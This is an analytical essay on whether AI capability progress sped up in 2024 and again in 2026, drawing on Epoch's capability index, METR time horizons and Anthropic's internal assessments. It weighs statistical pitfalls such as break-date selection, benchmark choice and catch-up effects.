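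The procedure has some weaknesses. The steps share most of their data, so ten steps provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. Epoch also constrained most of the curved candidates to bend upward and included no S-curve, so the procedure is better at comparing steady progress with acceleration than at finding a gradual slowdown. And Epoch had the benefit of hindsight when it included a candidate that puts reasoning models on their own line, which nobody fitting curves in 2023 would have listed.

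### How soon would a doubling show?

The September data allow a rough calculation of how long a change takes to detect. Thirteen reasoning models set records in the 21 months to June 2026, or about one every 1.75 months. Their scores rose by about 14 points a year and were typically 1.2 points above or below the fitted line.

Suppose the pace doubles to 28 points a year. An analyst fits a new line to the record models released since the change and compares its slope with the old one. With *n* models at equal intervals of Δ years and a scatter of *s* points, the standard error of the new slope, or the typical size of its error, is

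*s* / (Δ√(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12)).

A measured difference usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing that test, because noise can make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

| Record models since the change | Months from first to last | Standard error, points a year | Doubled pace, in standard errors | Pace up by half, in standard errors |
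|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 8.75 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

Detecting a doubling of the pace therefore takes four record models, or about six months, including the wait for the first. Detecting a 50% increase takes five or six models, or eight to ten months. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old pace exactly and knows when it changed. They also count from the first faster releases, and the research behind those releases may have sped up months earlier.

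Epoch's own forecast leads to a similar result. It gives a range that should contain the next record model with 90% probability. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, a model exactly on the new trend line would still have fallen inside that range until about 12 November, five months later.

The simulations by Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in only two to three months, but the task was easier. The simulated trend had no jump, so the new line had to start where the old one ended. In the calculation above, ruling out a jump would cut the number of models needed from four to two. The simulations also counted a detection whenever the ratio of the fitted slopes passed a threshold, whether or not the difference was statistically significant. This looser test led to a false alarm rate between 14% and 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed.

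The two approaches give similar results for the effect of noise. When Ho and colleagues made the noise eight times as large, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, and the formula gives a factor of about four. The results differ for the size of the acceleration, which made little difference to detection time in the simulations but matters as much as noise in the formula.

Recent acceleration is the hardest to detect because slopes measured over short periods are imprecise. For a given rate of releases, the slope's standard error shrinks roughly with the length of the period to the power of 1.5, so it is about eight times larger for three months of data than for a year. The newest scores are also the least certain. Epoch's 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3, from April 2025, and 6.4 points wide for Fable 5. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the index,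 explains that Claude Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were below the model's level and gave little information about how far above them it was.

### Ways to be fooled

More data would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't correct a poor choice of method, which can change the result a lot. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate, but alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

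A test for a change in trend with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst chose the date to test without looking at the scores. Choosing the date where a graph seems to bend is in effect testing many dates and keeping the most promising one. With ten candidate dates and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Tests on neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

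The chosen break date also affects the size of the apparent change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview divided the slope after a break by the slope before it, using the company's own version of the index. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rose to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio depends almost entirely on the difference between two scores. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the date for a reason independent of the scores, such as the introduction of a new training method, or by including the search for a date in the simulations that estimate the false alarm rate.

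More frequent releases can also look like acceleration. A curve fitted to individual releases gives more weight to busy periods, which is why Epoch also used daily series. But daily series can still be skewed by luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose companies go from releasing two equally capable models a quarter to releasing eight, and each score has a random error of about 1.2 points. The best of the eight will score about one point higher on average than the best of the two, even though the models are no more capable. At 14 points a year, that is nearly a month of apparent progress. This gain happens only once, but it can easily make the slope of a short series steeper.

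An unusually large training run causes a similar but larger error, because a curve that doesn't allow for a jump will show one as a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted a curve with a jump at Mythos Preview to METR's graph of Anthropic's models. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope began ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model. A jump could therefore account for part of the 1.9, but the slope still changed in both fits. However, there are few scores after Mythos Preview, and each feature added to the curve leaves less information for estimating the others.

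A company that falls behind and then catches up will improve faster than the frontier for a while. At the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3.1 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record with Fable 5. Its best score had risen by 15.6 points while the frontier had risen by 12.5, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from closing the gap. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments by a pseudonymous writer, made a broader version of this point after METR's report came out. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, so each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. The same improvement in training might have reached Anthropic later. One way to find out is to watch the frontier now that Anthropic is setting the records, because it will have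 to rise faster too if Anthropic keeps up its faster pace.

The choice of benchmarks can also create a break. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the current models, so they tend to test whatever those models are starting to do well. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this happened in 2024, when many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If the index gives more weight to the skills improving fastest, its slope will rise even if no skill improves faster than before. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards distinguish between models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. This is what the explanation predicts, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

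Ho and colleagues checked the index in two ways. They refitted it 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with ones the companies ignore. Models did better on the published ones by about two to three months of progress, a difference that could easily be chance. Both results support the index in general, but neither rules out Lewis's explanation. If the full set of benchmarks leans towards reasoning, random subsets will too, and the second check measured the size of the gap in scores, not whether it grew.

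Two indices that speed up at the same time confirm each other only if their errors are independent. METR's time horizons also seem to speed up in 2024, but Lewis thinks they may share the index's flaw. METR's original suite combined a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the level where models move from one set to the other. Long tasks may well be more sensitive to improvement, because they consist of many steps that all have to go right. A model that raises its success rate on single steps from 98% to 99% hardly looks better on one-step tasks, but its success rate on hundred-step tasks rises from 13% to 37%. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up once the measurement depends on the longer tasks.

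Evidence of acceleration would be more convincing if it came from a test that kept the same questions throughout and wasn't designed with reasoning models in mind. The closest example in Epoch AI's analysis is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, which showed no acceleration. Lewis counts this as evidence of a measurement flaw. However, WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

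## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on most measures. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, and METR's time horizons now double roughly every four months instead of every seven. It is less clear when the change happened, how much of it came from reasoning models, and whether it reached work other than mathematics and programming.

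### Epoch AI's three estimates

Epoch AI first measured the change using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two lines that met on each date, and kept the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

Two lines can fit the data more flexibly than one, so Epoch compared the models using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise a model for each extra parameter. Both favoured the break. By BIC, the data were about six times as probable with a break as without one. Epoch also resampled the records 2,000 times, and the model with a break scored better in 90% of the samples by AIC and about 80% by BIC. This is decent evidence of some acceleration, but its size and date are very uncertain. The 90% interval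 for the ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the one for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also compared the break only with a single straight line, not with a curve that steepens smoothly.

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress. It found acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index it had built from several mathematics benchmarks, but not in its WeirdML index. On the three measures that showed acceleration, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

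In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI figures and estimated that non-reasoning models were improving by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14.

| Epoch's analysis | Period covered | How Epoch divided the data | Slower pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis | December 2021 to December 2025 | At the best-fitting date, with no jump | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
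| April 2026, ECI and two other measures | From 2022 or 2023, depending on the measure | Reasoning and other models, with a jump | Differs by measure | Two to three times the slower pace |
| September 2026 | March 2023 to June 2026 | Reasoning and other models, with a jump | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

The slower pace fell from 8 to 6 mainly because Epoch's September update dropped the oldest models and started with GPT-4. In the first analysis, the record score rose from 104 in December 2021 to 119 in March 2022, faster than at any time since. But the scores of the three earliest record holders, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, are uncertain. Their 90% intervals are at least 27 points wide, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

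The estimate of the faster pace fell from 15.5 to 14 points a year because Epoch now allowed a jump between the two trend lines. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other line, a gap equal to almost nine months of progress at the old pace. If the lines have to meet, the second must start earlier and climb more steeply to cover that gap. The two September lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, seven months before any reasoning model came out. Epoch's original break date of April 2024 therefore doesn't show, by itself, that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived.

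The two methods also treat late non-reasoning models differently. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored well below o1, so it never held the overall record and did not affect the first analysis. In the September update, it is the last point on the non-reasoning line.

### How much depends on GPT-4

The figure of 6 points a year averages two very different periods. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11.1 points. Without GPT-4, a line through Epoch's non-reasoning record holders rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Compared with that rate, reasoning models improved only about 30% faster, though they still began with a jump.

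GPT-4 affects the overall record even more. Without it, the September data would show little sign that progress had ever been slower, because the 17 record holders from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 lie fairly close to a single line that rises by 15.8 points a year.

That is no reason to exclude GPT-4. It would have needed a score of about 112 to lie on the same line as its successors, but its 90% interval goes no lower than 120.8, so an imprecise score can't explain the difference. GPT-4 may have been far ahead of other models, in which case the record stayed flat for the next year partly because rivals were still catching up. The older data suggest that this isn't the full explanation. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3 Opus, the record rose by about 4 points a year, and even measured from the bottom of GPT-3.5's wide interval, it rose by only about 11 points a year.

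Progress was probably slower before 2024 than after. Reasoning models can't have started the speed-up, because some of it shows up in models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024, months before reasoning models existed.

### Time horizons

METR's original paper on time horizons, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". METR later published doubling times for three starting dates, using both versions of its task suite.

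| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for early models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The doubling time is shorter when the data start later, as one would expect if progress were accelerating. However, the interval for 2023 onwards includes the long-run figure of 196 days in version 1.0 and excludes it only in version 1.1, so some of the evidence for acceleration comes from the change of tasks. In January 2026, before version 1.1 came out, Cotra still saw "ambiguity" about whether the recent pace was faster than the long-run trend, and raised a forecast for the end of the year from just under 20 hours to 24 to allow for it.

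Time horizons go back further than reliable ECI scores, so they can help show whether the period after GPT-4 was unusually slow. In Epoch's copy of METR's data, the horizons on the old suite are 0.15 minutes for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled about every 198 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4, every 258 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every 143 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

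The middle figure is the least reliable. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling. An error that size matters little over the five doublings between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but a great deal over the 1.8 doublings that followed. Still, the comparison suggests that the size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. Progress in the latest stretch is 1.8 times as fast as in the slow period after GPT-4, but only 1.4 times as fast as in the years before GPT-4. Epoch's first analysis also found a speed-up of 40% in METR's data, with a break in October 2024.

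*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures could reflect either a more gradual change or a single break. If the doubling time had dropped from 210 days to 135 at the start of October 2024, the average for that year would have been 184 days.

The flat stretch in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks could also have caused an apparent speed-up, because the best models crossed it between GPT-4 and o1, in 2023 and 2024. Fithian's reanalysis makes this less likely, at least for METR's published figures. It also estimates each model's ability directly from its successes and failures on all 228 tasks, and once rescaled, those abilities are almost identical to METR's estimates. METR fits its curve on the mistaken assumption that difficulty rises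 evenly with the logarithm of human time, but this mistake happens to keep the flat stretch from distorting the trend much.

The faster pace seems to have lasted. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months on the chart that METR used until November 2026, close to the 131 days in version 1.1.

### The reasoning-model explanation

Epoch's main explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which brought three changes within a few months.

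Developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning after the main stage of training. Models also began to use more computation while answering. A language model uses a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word, so one that writes 10,000 words before it answers uses about a hundred times as much as one that writes 100. Writing out intermediate steps also let models build on earlier results or correct mistakes.

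These changes could lengthen time horizons because the ability to recover from errors matters most on tasks with many steps. In its original paper, METR attributed the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, though most of the models it studied came out before reasoning models.

The trend data can't show how much reinforcement learning, extra computation and written steps each contributed. The reasoning models have all three and the other models have little of any, so the difference between 14 points a year and 6 gives only their combined contribution, 8 points a year. Reinforcement learning could account for all of it, or the three could have contributed almost equally. Collecting more scores wouldn't help as long as the three changes always come together.

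Reinforcement learning and long chains of steps may not have separate effects. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain, and a model that hasn't learned this may gain little from writing one. In that case, most of the benefit would come from the combination and couldn't be divided between the two.

The comparison group of non-reasoning models also ends in February 2025, because Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The two lines therefore overlap for less than six months, and nobody can tell how fast models without these changes would have improved after that.

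Experiments on individual models can do better, because researchers can forbid the written steps without changing the training. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested models without these steps, known as a chain of thought, and found that time horizons doubled only about once a year. That points to a large role for the steps or for the computation used to produce them, since forbidding the steps removes both. The pattern may not last. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives that OpenAI model a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes without written steps, whereas the median forecast from the earlier data was 7 minutes by 2028.

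### Where the speed-up is missing

In Epoch's April 2026 analysis, a single straight line predicted WeirdML scores better than any of the accelerating curves. If reasoning models had made AI better at everything, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too.

If Epoch is right to blame WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools, the acceleration partly reflects what companies chose to train for. Whether a computer can check the answers can't fully explain it, because WeirdML is also scored automatically.

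The shortage of early WeirdML results may also have hidden a real change. Epoch's first forecast for the test used data up to January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models came out, so Epoch never used only data from before their release to predict later scores. WeirdML's flat result is a reason for caution about how general the speed-up was, but with so little early data, it doesn't outweigh the other three measures.

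However, those three measures are not fully independent. The mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Nobody has good evidence on whether progress on those tasks sped up in 2024, because few tests of them cover the years before and after. In METR's note on time horizons, the horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but a gap in levels doesn't show whether such skills also began to improve faster.

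There are few early data points, even where the speed-up is clearest. In the September data, only five models set an overall record in the 18 months before reasoning models arrived, compared with 13 in the 21 months afterwards. Four of the first five came out between February and June 2024, so GPT-4 is the only data point from 2023.

### One change or a steadily rising rate?

A single change of pace fits the ECI better than a steadily rising pace. A quadratic curve, whose pace rises steadily, is typically off by 2.2 points on the 18 record scores in the September data. Two lines that meet in early 2024 are off by 1.3 points, and two lines separated by a jump in September 2024 are off by 1.0. Both two-line fits have one more adjustable number than the quadratic, but that explains little of the difference.

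The quadratic is also about three points too high for the models of early 2024 and nearly four points too low for o1 in December. The scores rose more abruptly than a steadily accelerating curve would.

Time horizons don't settle whether progress sped up in 2024. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking, but few of those models came out after the supposed change. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis with newer models, found that four kinds of curve fitted equally well, including one with a constant doubling time and another whose doubling time steadily shrinks. AI would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if the doubling time is constant, but could reach it as early as July 2028 if the doubling time keeps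 shrinking.

The scores since the change are also compatible with a wide range of paths. If we fit a quadratic to the 13 reasoning models alone, the pace rises by 2.6 points a year each year, with a standard error of 2.5. The 95% confidence interval for the change in pace between September 2024 and June 2026 runs from a slowdown of about 30% to a tripling. A straight line is the simplest description consistent with these scores, but progress could still have accelerated a good deal further.

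There is strong evidence that progress in mathematics and programming has been faster since 2024 than in the two years before. The ECI gives moderately good evidence that the change was fairly sudden rather than a steadily rising rate, but the evidence from time horizons is weak. The size of the speedup is least certain, because "twice as fast" compares the new pace with a slower period for which the ECI data come mainly from GPT-4 and a few older models.

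## Did it speed up again in 2026?

Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025 than before, probably by 40% to 100%. The public frontier, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind also help set, has sped up much less, and possibly not at all. Much of the difference seems to come from Anthropic falling behind in 2025 and then catching up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the case for a new acceleration rests on METR's assessment of 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, who conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

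METR also saw a lot of internal data. Its own list, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, along with the training compute used in each area. METR also got benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

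METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

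Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. The redacted evidence is therefore a reason to take METR's conclusion seriously, but not to be more confident in it than METR is.

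An earlier document shows how redaction can change a reader's impression. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

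### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The evidence METR could publish is mainly a graph of AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which draws on the company's internal benchmark results. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. It then compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

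| METR's analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Its interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

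The most important assumption is how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 80% to 90%. The gain in ability is small if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the ones it had already solved, and large if they are much harder. Recent models are solving the hardest benchmark tasks, so this assumption affects how large recent progress appears relative to older progress. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. We therefore can't determine from the published scores whether Anthropic's pace barely changed or nearly tripled.

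METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its models improved less than the scores suggest and 1.9 is an overestimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate those models' scores and make 1.4 too low as an estimate of Anthropic's own acceleration. I expect both are partly true, but the published data don't distinguish between them.

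Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up of about two times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a program or a person can grade the result, and METR doesn't know how far the gains carry over to open-ended work. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research explains most of the current speed-up. The estimate surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

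### The public index stayed close to a straight line

Epoch AI's September analysis found no sign of a second acceleration. Its linear trend for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and projects a record score of 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0.

The autumn models scored a little above that line. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Opus 5.5 came out around the end of September, when the line was at about 166.4 and the interval was 163.0 to 172.1. Its score was about two months ahead of the trend, but well within the normal scatter.

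The table shows where the public record would have been if the frontier had sped up in October 2025 as much as METR's estimates did.

| | 9 June 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's straight line | 162.0 | 166.4 |
| 1.4 times that pace since October 2025 | 165.8 | 172.0 |
| 1.9 times that pace since October 2025 | 170.7 | 179.1 |
| Best public score | 162.5 | 169 |

The record score of 169 means the public frontier advanced about 20% faster than before, a change small enough that it is hard to tell from noise after only a year. If the pace had nearly doubled, the record would have been ten points higher.

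Even the 20% may not be real, because Epoch's scores change when it adds data. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, two to three points less than they had in October, a difference as large as the lead over the trend line. Epoch has also switched the index to a new statistical method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), so recent scores may not be exactly comparable with the September line.

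Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since topped the index, according to Hong. A model released in mid-November would have needed to score above 174 to fall outside Epoch's interval.

### Why Anthropic's trend is steeper

Unreleased models explain a small part of the difference. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once METR included recent internal models.

A growing delay before release would also make public progress look slower. Suppose employees got each model one month before the public in 2025 and three months before in 2026. A year of releases would then contain only ten months of internal progress, and a true pace of 29 points a year would look like 24. There are some signs that internal models' lead over public ones has grown. In METR's graph, according to dprkay, two unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same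 date, or about three weeks of progress. In early December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compares that with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. The 6.9-point gap is nearly three months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

The mix of benchmarks could matter more, since Anthropic's models are strongest in software. In Lee's figures, Fable 5.1 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra overall but three points ahead on software engineering. An index that gives more weight to coding and agent tasks would therefore rank Anthropic higher. It would also show a faster trend if Anthropic had improved most at those tasks.

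A simple check is to follow Anthropic's public models on Epoch's index, which leaves out both the unreleased models and Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

| Anthropic's best public model | Score | Best score from any company | Anthropic's pace since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.5 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 141.8 | 142.7 | 15.5 points a year |
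| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 146.9 | 150.0 | 8.6 points a year |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 22.4 points a year |

From February 2024 to September 2025, Anthropic averaged 12.9 points a year, so its later pace was 1.7 times as fast. Most of the acceleration METR measured therefore also appears on the public index, as nostalgebraist observed. Hidden models and a favourable choice of benchmarks can't be the main reason Anthropic's trend differs from the frontier's.

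The table suggests instead that Anthropic was catching up after slowing down in the seven months before September 2025. METR itself warns that a slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase. The recent pace is only 1.4 times Anthropic's pace in the year to February 2025, before the slowdown.

If Anthropic has kept improving at its faster pace since taking the lead, the public record should be rising faster too. The record rose by 6.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Opus 5.5 in September, or about 21 points a year. But if three of those points came from Epoch's re-estimates, the pace was about 12 points a year. OpenAI had matched Anthropic by October, so the record no longer depended on Anthropic alone.

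### Was Claude Mythos Preview a one-off jump?

People first argued about a new acceleration in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Todd asked whether one had begun in the previous three months. The model's unusually high AECI score could have been a fluke, or it could have come from Anthropic catching up, an unusually large training run or a real change of pace. The measured acceleration depended heavily on that one model, so there was too little data to choose between these explanations.

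A large training run was a plausible explanation because Mythos was in a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. One outside guess was that its training took around 10²⁷ operations. That would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend, but the run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

In Epoch's public scores, Fable 5, a public model of the same class, is 4.8 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out twelve days earlier. That is about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, which is why the jump impressed people. But it hardly moved the frontier, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April, less than a point below Fable 5.

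The models that followed make a pure one-off jump unlikely. Mowshowitz thinks a one-off jump was a defensible reading of the public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out. The refits by dprkay support a combination of a jump and faster growth, since AECI rose more than 1.6 times as fast as before even after allowing for a jump at Mythos.

The smaller models have sped up too. On Epoch's index, Opus models gained 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.1, and 17.5 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, which is 1.4 times as fast. On AECI, dprkay found that models outside the Mythos class were recently gaining almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. They can't keep gaining faster for long, because they would soon overtake the larger models. A likely reason for their speedup is that Anthropic could use Mythos to help train them, in which case their progress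 is partly a delayed effect of the jump to Mythos.

METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's trend steepened simply because it spent more on compute. It is less clear whether METR's claim rules out one unusually large training run as the cause, and dprkay wasn't sure how to read the claim either.

This suggests that Mythos brought a real jump and that the pace also rose, but by less than the headline figure. In dprkay's view, Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. The data are consistent with this view, but also with several others, because they include few models after Mythos and those models' scores are uncertain.

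### Did other developers speed up?

No other leading developer shows a speed-up like Anthropic's on Epoch's index. The table compares each developer's progress before and after its best model of September 2025, starting in spring 2024.

| Developer | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4, up to Fable 5 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | 16.9 | 16.5, up to GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.0 |
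| Google DeepMind | 17.6 | 14.9, up to Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8 |
| Chinese developers combined | 14.6 | 15.5, up to Kimi K3 | 1.1 |

Each rate depends on just two scores, so small differences mean little and the choice of starting point can matter a lot. If the Chinese series begins with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 instead of DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, the earlier pace falls to 7.6 points a year and progress seems to have doubled in speed.

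None of these developers has a public equivalent of METR's assessment, and neither Google DeepMind nor the Chinese companies have published a long series of internal capability scores. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports a different measure, how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of two means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

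These measurements show a much sharper break than AECI does. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

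That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast, because perplexity after pretraining leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. The measure therefore missed most of the progress that reasoning models brought. The recent ratio also looks larger because the earlier trend was very slow.

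The break could also be another case of catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the perplexity trend should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

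It is still odd that such a large improvement in pretraining hasn't changed OpenAI's capability trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model might predict the next word much better but gain less from reasoning at length, which would leave its benchmark scores on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its usual reports.

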